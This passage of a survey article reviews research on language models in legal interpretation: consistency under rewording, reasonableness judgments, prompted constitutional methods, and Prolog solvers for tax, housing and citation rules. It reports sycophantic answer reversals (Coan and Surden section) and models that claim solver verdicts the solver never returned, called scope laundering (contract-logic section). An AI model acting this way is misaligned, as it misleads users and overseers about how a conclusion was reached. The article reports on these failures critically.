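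Netzwoche's *Sprachmodelle klingen schlüssig* (2026) reports that another group at the University of Zurich compared models directly with people. The 190 participants came from nine "mini-publics", small groups of randomly selected citizens who discuss a policy issue with a moderator. After the discussions, they answered questions on subjects such as climate adaptation and migration, and the researchers put the same questions to 60 models. The researchers tested whether a model's reasons were connected to its preferred policies as people's were, not whether its answers were correct. For 43 of the models, they found no difference from chance. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, beat chance in 73% of the tests, and the median model did so in 40%.

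Many models gave much the same reasons as the participants but drew different conclusions. One strongly agreed that climate change is a serious problem, yet preferred milder measures than people who held the same view. That is not necessarily a mistake, because someone can take climate change seriously and still think a particular measure is too expensive. The study judged the models against human reasoning, so it shows that most of these models reason differently from people about policy, but not whether the models or people reason better.

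## Do models keep their answer when a legal question is reworded or contested?

Judges have begun to ask language models what legal words mean. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots about a disputed insurance contract and about the federal Sentencing Guidelines, as Waldon, Schneider and colleagues recount in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*. The insurance dispute depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping".

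Even when a legal question has no answer key, researchers can check whether a model keeps its answer. Whether a changed answer is a fault depends on the reason for the change. A judge should not decide differently because a lawyer has put the question in the negative, but she may if she adopts another method of interpretation, since the method is part of what she is applying. When a party raises a counterargument, she should change her mind only if it is a good one.

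### One insurance claim, nine questions

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in *Prompting from the bench*, using 138 short cases based on real insurance contracts. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to any "accessories" in or on it, and a minor accident damages his GPS navigation system. The model has to decide whether the policy covers the loss, based on how ordinary English speakers understand "accessory".

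The simplest format is a yes-or-no question about whether Steve has cover. Another is a question about whether the model agrees with the statement that he does not. The policy and the facts are the same in both, so a model that answers "yes" to the first question should answer "no" to the second. The other seven formats put "no" before "yes", use a direct question about whether Steve lacks cover, have the model agree or disagree with other versions of the statement, or offer two lettered options in either order.

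Fifteen models answered every case in all nine formats, which gives 2,070 combinations of a case and a model. In 2,061 of them, the model gave both verdicts at least once across the nine formats. With one large version of Meta's Llama, changing the question from "do you agree that he has cover" to "do you agree that he does not" changed the share of cases judged covered by 46 percentage points.

Only nine of the 2,070 results were unanimous, about as many as coin tosses would produce. Nine tosses all land the same way about once in 256 attempts, or eight times in 2,070. But not all the models were guessing. GPT-4 was unanimous on only five cases, but on average 7.4 of its nine answers agreed, compared with 5.7 for a coin. On 63 other cases, its answer differed in only one format.

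Most of the odd answers came from four formats, three of which involve disagreement or a negative statement. People also struggle when asked whether they disagree that Steve lacks cover. A model that tends to answer "yes" will also contradict itself, because "yes" means "covered" in some formats and "not covered" in others. Part of the instability therefore comes from trouble reading the question, and is weak evidence of how the model understands "accessory". But this doesn't explain all of it, since the answers were unanimous in only 33% of cases even without those four formats.

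Some contradictions may also reflect indecision. A person who finds a case too close to call could decline to agree either that Steve has cover or that he doesn't. People who judged the same cases in an earlier survey could choose "can't decide", but the models had to choose one answer or the other. Indecision is a less convincing explanation when a model changes its verdict because two lettered options have been swapped.

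Nearly all of the 15 models had little training beyond the first round on large quantities of text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom had argued that this text lets models predict how ordinary people use words. The results are strong evidence against that argument, but weaker evidence against current chatbots, which undergo much more training. Purushothama and colleagues also summarise a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was relatively steady when the wording changed.

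Tests on non-legal questions also suggest that models have improved, though negation remains difficult. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered consistently in 86.6% of the groups of reworded logic questions. For groups with nested negation, it was consistent in only 50% without reasoning and 94% with reasoning.

### Do the answers match what people think?

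A model can answer consistently and still misjudge ordinary meaning, so Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with the earlier survey, in which more than 1,300 people had judged the insurance cases. GPT-4 in the plain yes-or-no format came closest to the survey answers. Its scores explained 60% of the variation between cases in the share of people who thought the claim was covered. With a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers, those scores matched the majority view in 83% of cases, while always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%.

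One of GPT-4's misses concerns a sculptor, Belinda, who fills an upstairs bath with paint to dip her sculptures. The bath cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people did. The question drew attention to the words "internal source", and a leaking bath is certainly internal. The model may have checked that condition and skipped the one about water, which would be a failure of subsumption rather than a different view of what "internal source" means.

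Martínez, in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, found similar rates of agreement using disputes that US courts had decided, but drew a more favourable conclusion. The models predicted how people read a legal text about as well as judges who relied on dictionaries and the traditional canons (rules of thumb for reading statutes). Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should be cautious about using a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning when it is. That is a good reason not to take a model's answer at face value, but it gives judges little reason to prefer dictionaries if those are wrong equally often.

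"Reasonable" is harder to apply than "accessory" because it requires judging what someone ought to do as well as how speakers use the term. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. They asked about half of the people for a reasonable amount and the rest for an ideal one. They asked each model for a reasonable amount 20 times per question and told it not to write out any reasoning.

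The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied much less. On the landlord question, nearly all the models' answers were 24 hours. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes treat a standard as if it were a rule. However, the question gave the models no circumstances to consider, such as a burst pipe or a tenant who works nights. A test of whether they treat 24 hours as a fixed rule would need to add such facts and check whether the answer changes.

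The models also tended to be more generous to governments and companies:

| Question | Median person | Median model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

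Patel and colleagues write that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with answers of 10 days and 90 days to the same question. The models may have been drawing on actual law. US federal law generally gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final deportation order, and California presumes that 24 hours' notice from a landlord is reasonable. If so, the models' answers reflected the law, while people answered with what seemed fair to them. The prompt asked for a "legally reasonable" quantity, which could mean either. Knowledge of the law would not explain the models' answer about car safety.

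Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found the opposite pattern, with models following lay intuitions even when these diverge from legal doctrine. Like ordinary consumers, they treated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. Arbel also found that models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at judging how much each one matters. This suggests that models are more reliable for predicting the direction of an effect than for estimating a quantity, such as a number of days.

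### Changing the method of interpretation

Judges disagree about how to read a constitution's text as well as about what it means. Originalists look for the meaning the public would have given the words when they were adopted. Living constitutionalists allow the meaning to develop with society. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden tested what happens when a user tells GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus which method to follow. Both models were current in 2024 and have long since been superseded.

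They told each model to act as a Supreme Court justice and to write a three-page opinion based on the law as it stood on 1 June 2022. One question was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability (the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb) are unconstitutional. The other was whether the Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions. The two models gave the same answers throughout:

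| Instruction | Are all such abortion bans unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| No method specified | Yes | No |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes |

When the prompt specified no interpretive method, both models followed the precedents then in force on abortion and admissions. The Supreme Court soon decided both questions the other way. A short instruction to be an originalist reversed both answers. A longer description of originalism added that the original meaning is often unclear and that a judge may then consider precedent, prudence and moral reasoning. That description restored the first answer on abortion but not on admissions.

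These reversals are proper, because a model that gave the same opinion as an originalist and as a living constitutionalist would have ignored its instructions. The harder problem is who chooses the instructions. Under the long description, the original meaning counted as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum, whose work the description follows, suggests that the threshold lies between 60% and 90%. Setting it at 75% in the prompt is therefore a constitutional choice, which readers of the finished opinion may never see.

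Coan and Surden generalise this into a law of conservation of judgment. They argue that value judgments removed from one part of the interpretive process reappear in another, so a judge who hands a case to a model moves the judgment into the prompt or the model. They concede that the comparison with the conservation of energy is only rough.

When the prompt doesn't specify an interpretive method, the choice of model can determine the answer. Coan and Surden also asked two models whether the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house without permission under the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes. The models reached opposite conclusions because one took the word "soldier" literally and the other did not.

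Moving the judgment into the choice of prompt could still be useful. A court could publish one prompt in advance for all cases of a kind. Somebody would still have to choose a threshold and a method, but they would choose once, in public, and without knowing whom the choice would help. A judge who tries out prompts privately during a case has none of those safeguards.

### Supplying the doctrine

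Besides a provision's text and a method for interpreting it, courts usually have doctrine, the tests and precedents that earlier decisions have built up around the provision. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, examined whether giving a model doctrine improves its work. They used 13 cases on freedom of assembly under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Seven model configurations received a short summary of the facts, predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and wrote out the Court's likely reasons.

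The researchers varied what else each model received. One version added an outline of the Court's four-stage analysis: whether Article 11 applies, whether the state interfered, whether it had a justification, and what follows. Others added passages retrieved from the Court's own guide to its case law, or material from a network that links legal tests to questions and precedents. In the most elaborate version, GPT-5 first turned both kinds of material into a roadmap for the case. The table gives the share of correct predictions for all seven configurations and for three of them:

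| Material supplied | All seven | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 73% | 77% | 64% | 85% |
| Outline of the doctrine | 75% | 77% | 77% | 92% |
| Retrieved passages | 80% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Network of tests and precedents | 87% | 92% | 87% | 85% |
| Passages and network side by side | 90% | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Roadmap written by GPT-5 | 96% | 100% | 85% | 100% |

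The outline alone produced no significant gain. Perhaps the models already knew the stages of the analysis but lacked the detailed rulings needed to work through them. Retrieved passages raised average accuracy by 7 to 23 points, but GPT-5 did much worse with them than with the facts alone. There were only 13 cases, so each one is worth nearly eight points, and the figures for single models could easily look different with another set.

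A model can predict a decision correctly because the decision was in its training data. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had training data that ended before the Court decided the 13 cases, so their improvement with retrieved passages is the best evidence here that doctrine itself helped. Results with the roadmap are more doubtful evidence, even for these two models, because GPT-5 wrote the roadmap and may have been trained on some of the decisions.

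AI graders also scored the written reasons on criteria such as depth of analysis and use of precedent. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.64 with the facts alone to 0.78 with the roadmap, and the clearest gains were in citing precedents and sources. Higher scores were associated with correct predictions, but they explained very little of the variation in correctness. Some of the graders were also among the models being tested, so the scores are weaker evidence than the accuracy of the predictions.

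The roadmap is a good example of conserved judgment. It labels each issue as critical, important or routine and lists the questions likely to decide the case. Engel and colleagues stress that it contains no legal conclusions. But a lawyer who gets to choose the decisive question is often much closer to winning, and GPT-5 made that choice before the other model began to write.

### After a counterargument

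Coan and Surden then challenged every answer. When GPT-4 found the abortion bans unconstitutional while deciding in the manner of the liberal justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, they told it to consider that the Constitution never mentions abortion, that abortion was widely illegal when the Fourteenth Amendment was adopted, and that lower courts had struggled to apply the existing test. Next, they told it to rewrite its decision with a clear yes or no. They challenged Claude in a similar way, and both models reversed themselves in every case.

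The arguments in this example had some force, and a majority of the Supreme Court relied on several of them when it overruled *Roe v. Wade* later that June. A court should sometimes want a model to change its answer in response to a strong argument, so the changed answers alone prove little.

The reversals are more damaging because the counterarguments were standard ones that, according to Coan and Surden, any first-year law student could formulate. A judge who has written three pages on abortion should already have considered that the Constitution doesn't mention it. Either the first opinion left out an obvious objection, or the model changed its answer in response to an objection it had already taken into account. Brennan and Marshall knew these arguments and still voted for a right to abortion in *Roe*. An appeal to the law of 1868 carries limited weight for a judge who thinks constitutional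 meaning develops, so a model that changes its answer in response to that appeal is no longer applying its assigned method.

Coan and Surden link the reversals to sycophancy, the tendency of models to give the answer the user seems to want. The instruction to rewrite the decision may have encouraged this by suggesting that the first answer was unwelcome. To separate sycophancy from open-mindedness, a tester would need to try bad arguments as well as strong ones, and perhaps a bare "are you sure?". The bad arguments and the bare question should sway a sycophantic model but not one that responds to reasons.

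The two professors present their work as an illustration, not a robust experiment. They suggest that a fuller version would give the models both parties' briefs and run hundreds or thousands of queries. Providing both briefs would also be fairer, since a court hears both sides before it decides, while these models received one side's arguments after they had answered. Newer models' steadiness under rewording does not show how they would respond to a challenge, because parsing a negative correctly and keeping an answer when a user disputes it are different abilities.

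### Are human judges any steadier?

Defenders of legal AI reply that people are unreliable too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites *Noise*, a 2021 book on unwanted variation in the judgments of professionals, including judges. On most questions in the reasonableness study, people disagreed with one another far more than the models did. Framing affects judges as well. Engel and colleagues discuss the view that doctrine constrains judges largely through a framing effect, by drawing their attention to some aspects of a dispute and away from others. On that view, the law frames questions on purpose, and a judge who did not respond to framing would be a poor judge.

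*Generative Gap Filling* also criticises an experiment in which the legal scholar Jonathan Choi had a model generate 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes, because Choi reports how widely the answers spread but not how often the verdict flips. This is fair, since a model that moves from 60% to 80% in favour of one party has not changed its verdict. The criticism does not apply to the results on the insurance cases, where Purushothama and colleagues counted verdicts.

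Disagreement between people is also different from inconsistency within one person. Two judges may disagree about whether a GPS unit is an accessory, but each may still give the same answer in all nine formats. A proper comparison would ask the same people the question in all nine formats, with enough time in between for them to forget their earlier answers.

A litigant can cheaply and easily put a case to a model a hundred times in slightly different words and keep the best answer, which is not possible with a judge. Purushothama and colleagues warn of such "prompt shopping" by parties with an interest in the outcome. *Generative Gap Filling* treats it as an advantage that a model's uncertainty can be measured, because legal actors can then choose when to be sceptical. A court could, for example, ask a question in many forms and rely on the model only where the answers agree.

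If a court had required all nine formats to agree, GPT-4 would have given a usable verdict in only five of the 138 insurance cases. If the court had allowed one format to differ, that number would have risen to 68. Agreement across formats also doesn't show that the shared answer is right. In the follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly consistent answers but still often read the insurance policies differently from the people who might buy them.

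## Can models apply long, interlocking rules, and does a logic program help?

A statute can be hard to apply even when nobody disputes what its words mean. Suppose a country taxes income above 20,000 at 10%. The threshold drops by half for spouses who file separately, unless they lived apart all year. Dana earned 50,000, files separately from her husband and lived apart from him all year. Because of the exception, her threshold stays at 20,000, so she owes 10% of 30,000, which is 3,000. A reader who misses the exception will use a threshold of 10,000 and answer 4,000.

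In a real tax code, these pieces rarely appear in one paragraph. The rate may be in one section and the definition of a married person in another, with a cross-reference to an exception in a third. The reader has to find every relevant provision, attach each exception to the right condition, apply them all to the facts and then do the arithmetic.

Small error rates compound over such a chain. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, it would get all the steps right about 66% of the time over eight steps and about 36% of the time over twenty. To get all eight steps right 95% of the time, it would need about 99.4% accuracy on each.

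Real errors are correlated, because a model that misreads the definition of a spouse will probably misread it in every section that uses the word. Some errors also don't change the answer. A model that ignores the exception for couples who live apart still computes the right tax for single people.

### Leaving the deduction to a solver

One remedy is to have the model do only the reading. It translates the rules and facts into a logic program, and a solver, which is an ordinary program that derives conclusions from formal statements, works out the answer. Many of the legal experiments use Prolog, a programming language from the 1970s with a long history in legal expert systems. In Prolog, Dana's case could look like this:

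```
threshold(P, 10000) :- fact(P, files_separately), \+ fact(P, lived_apart).
threshold(P, 20000) :- \+ threshold(P, 10000).
tax(P, T) :- income(P, I), threshold(P, H), T is max(0, I - H) / 10.
income(dana, 50000).
fact(dana, files_separately).
fact(dana, lived_apart).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and "\+" means that Prolog cannot prove what follows. The first line sets the threshold at 10,000 for anyone who files separately, unless Prolog can prove that the person lived apart from their spouse. The second line sets it at 20,000 for everyone else. Prolog always calculates a tax of 3,000 from these six lines. It cannot skip an exception that is in the program, and an auditor can trace the result line by line.

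### Tax returns by logic program

Several tests of this division of labour use SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, which Nils Holzenberger and colleagues published in 2020. It consists of nine sections of US federal tax law, edited to be self-contained and unambiguous, and 376 invented cases. The task in 276 of the cases is to answer yes or no on whether a provision applies as claimed, and in the other 100 it is to calculate how much tax someone owes. According to *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests that includes SARA, the sections depend on one another so much that nearly all of the text is relevant to any tax calculation. People translated every section and case into Prolog by hand, and a solver using those translations gets every case right.

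*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) tested models on the 100 calculations in three ways. In the first, the model read the statutes and the case and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it wrote a Prolog program for both the rules and the facts. In the third, it received the human translation of the statutes and translated only the case, with five similar cases and their translations as examples. If a program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar.

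The table gives correct and wrong answers out of 100. The remaining cases went unanswered.

| Model | Calculates directly | Translates rules and case | Translates case only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 correct, 24 wrong | 53 correct, 13 wrong | 86 correct, 9 wrong |
| o3 | 56 correct, 44 wrong | 75 correct, 15 wrong | 81 correct, 13 wrong |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 correct, 52 wrong | 39 correct, 31 wrong | 87 correct, 8 wrong |
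| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 correct, 26 wrong | 38 correct, 10 wrong | 40 correct, 16 wrong |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 correct, 78 wrong | 11 correct, 43 wrong | 78 correct, 18 wrong |

Only o3 got more answers right by writing the whole program than by calculating directly. All five models gave fewer wrong answers when they wrote the program, because a program that crashes gives no answer, while a model that calculates directly nearly always produces a figure.

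The human translation of the statutes made a much bigger difference. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models, went from getting fewer than half of the cases right to getting about 80 or more right. This suggests translating the statute is the hard part, and turning one person's circumstances into Prolog is fairly easy for most of these models. The five examples probably helped too, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the coded rules.

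### The price of a wrong answer

A tax adviser who is wrong by a dollar does less harm than one who is wrong by a million, so Jurayj and colleagues also put a price on each result. They imagine a company that files people's returns and pays for its own mistakes. For each case it pays:

- the excess, if it overstates the tax;
- 20% of the shortfall, if it understates the tax by more than both $5,000 and 10% of the true amount;
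- $270, the average cost to an American of filing a return, if the system gives no answer and a professional has to take over;
- nothing otherwise.

The average cost over all 100 cases is the break-even price, the least the company could charge without losing money. Sending everyone to a professional costs $270 per case by definition. When GPT-5 calculated directly, the break-even price was $299, so a company would have done slightly better by sending everyone to a professional, even though GPT-5 got 76 cases right. The price for o3 was $6,432, because a few huge overstatements can greatly raise the average. It was $505 for a much smaller reasoning model that got only 38 cases right.

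With programs instead of direct calculation, o3's price fell to $47. GPT-5 with the human translation of the statutes had the lowest price, $15.78, with a margin of error of about $10 either way. Accepting an answer only when two separate attempts agreed cut GPT-4.1's price from $248 to $40 but raised GPT-5's by $13.50, to about $29. That increase equals the professional fees for the five additional cases GPT-5 left unanswered, averaged over 100 cases. Its mistakes did not become more costly.

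The measure improves on counting correct answers, but it ignores small underestimates. If Dana owes $3,000, an answer of $4,000 costs the company $1,000, while an answer of zero costs it nothing because the shortfall is below $5,000. A company could therefore lower its price by biasing its answers slightly downwards. The price also excludes the work of translating the statutes by hand, which is manageable for nine edited sections but would be far greater for the whole tax code.

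### Old cases with new numbers

SARA has been public since 2020, and OpenAI used it to demonstrate GPT-4 at its launch, so newer models may have seen the cases in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reasoners or Translators?* by asking models to pick the original wording of a case from a set of close paraphrases. After correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o scored 25–29%. Models that recognised more of the original wording also tended to do better on the yes-or-no questions.

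The researchers then changed the numbers in the statutes and cases, which leaves the reasoning much the same but makes memorised answers useless. Averaged over twelve models, accuracy on the tax calculations fell from 58% to 50% when the models calculated directly, but only from 83% to 80% when they translated the case and a solver applied human-coded rules. The solver had an advantage because the researchers updated the coded rules themselves, so the models never had to translate the amended statute. After a real change in the law, somebody would have to update those rules.

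This study also reports newer scores for the original cases. GPT-5.1 did best at direct calculation with 82%, while GPT-4o scored 10%. With the solver, GPT-4o also reached 82%, and all twelve models scored between 72% and 90%. Most of the gap between old and new models on this task therefore came from deduction and arithmetic, which a solver does perfectly.

The solver didn't help on the yes-or-no questions. Gemini 3 Pro got 95% right when it answered directly and 87% through Prolog, and all the other models in that comparison also did better without Prolog. The loss came from questions about concepts, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, where the Prolog route scored about 80% and direct answers mostly scored around 90%. When a question takes little calculation, the solver helps little, and the translation into Prolog can introduce errors.

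### DeonticBench

People have translated very few statutes into Prolog, so a more realistic test has the model do the translation. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks in deontic reasoning, or reasoning about what rules require, permit or forbid. It combines SARA with tasks on airline baggage policies, state housing law and a new set of immigration appeals. The model receives the relevant rules and facts, then either answers directly or writes a Prolog program for a solver to run. When writing Prolog, it may also get worked examples.

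The published results cover a hard subset of each area:

| Area | Tasks | In hard subset | Best hard-subset score | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax, amount owed | 100 | 35 | 45.8% | Prolog, no examples |
| Federal tax, yes or no | 276 | 30 | 70.0 F1 | Direct answer |
| Baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 95.5% | Prolog with examples |
| State housing law | 5,314 | 78 | 46.8 F1 | Prolog with examples |
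| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 71.5 F1 | Direct answer |

The summary of *DeonticBench* gives slightly lower best scores, 44.4% for the tax amounts and a macro-F1 of 46.6 for housing law. The F1 figures are all macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", here multiplied by 100. F1 for "yes" is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct yeses, FP the number of wrong yeses and FN the number of yeses the model missed. F1 for "no" is calculated the same way. A coin toss scores about 50 if both answers are equally common.

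These scores come from tasks that Dou and colleagues picked because models fail them. They ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on every task, kept tasks with at least one failure as candidates, and removed ambiguous ones by hand. The subsets are also small, so o3's 44.4% on tax amounts has a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 60%.

The housing scores need particular caution. When models answered directly, they scored between 17 and 32, well below the 50 expected from guessing, so they mostly gave the opposite of the official answer. Selecting for failures explains part of this, but some official answers may also be debatable.

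Results also depend on how the test is set up. GPT-5.1 solved 82% of the SARA calculations for Kordjamshidi and colleagues, so it must have solved at least 40% of the 35 hard cases, even if it got every easier one right. In *DeonticBench* it solved 16% of those hard cases when answering directly. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of translation into logic, warns that comparisons between papers are unreliable because researchers have no standard way of running these tests.

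The types of error are more informative than the scores. Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the largest share (42% with examples and 52% without) came from applying the correct rule to the wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status. These are failures of subsumption, which a solver cannot fix. Most of the baggage errors were numerical.

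Worked examples raised o3's score on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8% but lowered its score on tax cases from 44.4% to 15.2%. Both the airline's policy and the tax statutes stay the same from case to case, so being able to reuse rules from an example program doesn't by itself explain the gain on baggage fees.

Dou and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. With worked examples in the prompt, training on correct programs raised its accuracy on hard baggage tasks from 16% to 54%. Preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good output, brought it to 60%. Accuracy on the hard tax calculations stayed below 10% throughout, and the researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning does not make models reliable at these tasks.

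The result doesn't support so general a conclusion. The reinforcement learning stage limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, while the reference programs for the hard tax cases average 1,236, so the model could hardly have practised writing them in full. The reward was also unusual, because a program that ran but gave a wrong answer earned nothing, while one that failed to run could earn up to a fifth of the full reward for using the right names. This makes some sense if giving no answer is safer than giving a wrong one, but it also rewards programs that don't work.

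Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) followed up with *DAR*, in which models looked up provisions as needed instead of reading all the rules at once. This improved the best results on the hard subsets, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks and used far more tokens. Most of the models in *DeonticBench* date from 2025, so its scores don't show what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

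### Five hundred pages on citations

Newer models have been tested on a different set of long and mostly clear rules, those of the *Bluebook*, the standard manual of legal citation in the United States. It runs to more than 500 pages. Under one rule, when a writer combines "e.g." with another signal, the comma before "e.g." must be in italics and the comma after it must not.

Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, gave six models 914 tasks that supply the full details of a source and ask for a correct citation, plus 1,144 that only ask the model to fill a gap in a citation. The answers come from two legal writing textbooks and from footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review*. A citation is correct only if it matches the answer exactly, including italics and small capitals, apart from stray spaces and a final full stop. The overall score gives more weight to the source types law reviews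 cite most.

With reasoning off, the models got 42.6% of the full citations right on average. Claude Opus 5 did best with 51.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash worst with 22.7%. Turning reasoning on for GPT-5.6 Sol added only about five points. The models did better in the style for court documents (57.7%) than in the style for law reviews (27.5%), and they got only 6.6% of citations to statutes from electronic sources right.

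Many of these errors are typographical. When Dahl and Martínez ignored typeface, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning on got 64.5% of the law review citations right instead of 25.3%. Other mistakes would mislead a reader. Models swapped the parties to a case, left out an author and invented a published source for an unpublished decision. One citation reported that a higher court had reversed a decision but omitted "on other grounds", which wrongly suggests that the cited point no longer stands. Dahl and Martínez say errors this serious are rare.

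Students do considerably better than models at legal citation. In 2025, five American law reviews gave a reasoning model the citation exam they set for prospective editors. Most used o3, and one used GPT-5. At four of the five, the model scored below every student who was accepted.

The main test did not include the manual, so a model could get a citation wrong because it had not learned the rule, not because it misapplied it. With the relevant pages in the prompt and reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of correct citations rose from 42.2% to 63.1%. Missing rules therefore explain a good part of its failures, but it still got more than a third of the citations wrong when the prompt included them.

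Dahl and Martínez then split the work, much as the tax researchers had. A model sorted each citation's details into labelled fields, such as volume, page and court, and a conventional program applied the rules. Average accuracy rose to 75.0%, and the best model reached 85.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest model on its own, rose to 77.0%. When the fields were correct, the program properly formatted every citation in the test and 98.2% of 228 new ones, so nearly all the remaining errors came from the model's sorting.

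### When the translation is wrong

A solver cannot check whether a program states the law or the facts correctly. If a model leaves out the last line of Dana's program, Prolog can no longer prove that she lived apart, so it treats that as false and returns 4,000, a wrong answer from a valid derivation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) describes the same limit in mathematical proof checkers, which guarantee that a proof is valid but not that it proves what the original text says. In that study, language models that checked translations for faithfulness missed some altered premises.

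*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem using clauses from real confidentiality agreements. A model has to decide whether a statement follows from a clause, contradicts it or does neither. In logic, a statement follows from a clause if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false, which is a stricter standard than ordinary legal reading. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer may well infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this needs the further premise that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabelled the dataset by the strict standard, 89 statements moved from "follows" or "contradicts" to "neither".

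Five models translated the clauses into logic, and the researchers ran a solver called Z3 to classify the translations. They also told each model to run the solver on the same translations and report the verdict itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate in both setups, at 74.5% when the researchers ran the solver and 83.0% when the model reported the verdict. All five models' reported verdicts were more accurate than the verdicts from the researchers' solver runs.

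However, the models often reported a definite verdict that the solver had not returned. The share of such cases ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen if programs that failed to run are excluded. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, meaning that the model reasons informally and presents the result as the output of a formal procedure. Someone who only wants the right classification may still prefer the model's verdict, since ignoring a bad translation can improve accuracy. But the solver was meant to provide a derivation that a person could check, and in these cases the verdict did not come from that derivation.

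The solver did worse partly because of errors in the translations. Some programs never ran, even after three rounds of repair (almost a quarter of DeepSeek-V3.2's, but none of Claude's). Others contained rules that weren't in the contract. One translation took a clause that only required the parties to return materials on request and added extra permissions and obligations that outlasted the agreement. Some of the measured errors are also open to dispute, since two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels. They differed mostly over whether a statement needed an unstated assumption.

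### Asking the model smaller questions

A model has less room to invent rules if an expert writes the rule in logic and the model only reports on the facts. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) tries this on hearsay, which American evidence law defines as an out-of-court statement that a party introduces to prove that what it asserts is true. In one example, a police officer asks Martin whether he punched James, and Martin smiles and nods. The model first identifies the possible statement (the nod), what it asserts (that Martin punched James) and the issue in dispute. It then decides whether the nod counts as a statement, whether it happened out of court and whether it is introduced to prove the punch. A solver then combines the answers.

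The researchers also made the model choose between opposites, such as "in court" and "out of court", because models tend to find the properties they are asked to look for and overlook the opposites. On 95 test cases, F1 was 0.929 for o1 and 0.867 for o3-mini, up from 0.714 and 0.74 with a prompt that simply contained a few solved cases.

The gain probably came mostly from making the model match the facts to each condition separately, as German law students learn to do, and little of it from the solver. The hearsay rule only requires that every condition holds, and a model needs little help to check that once it has judged each one. The model still has to settle questions of interpretation, such as whether a nod is a statement.

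Wang and colleagues would give some of these questions to a lawyer. When a solver finds that a statement neither follows from a clause nor contradicts it, software can look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result. The lawyer then accepts or rejects those assumptions instead of checking the whole translation. For the clause on using confidential information, the lawyer would only need to decide whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

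## Does longer reasoning make rule application better or worse?

If models misapply rules because they reason too little before answering, longer reasoning should correct many of their mistakes. The best test is to give the same questions to the same model, or to two closely matched versions of it, with and without a reasoning trace.

The table below covers the German cases of Nagl and colleagues, the *Bluebook* citations of Dahl and Martínez, and four other tasks. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, models compare a new trade secret dispute with a precedent. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to find particular kinds of clause in commercial contracts. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether a model picks the right version of a statute that has changed over time. In *The Cognitive Penalty*, Rizvi (2026) had a small model check proposals against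 a blockchain organisation's constitution.

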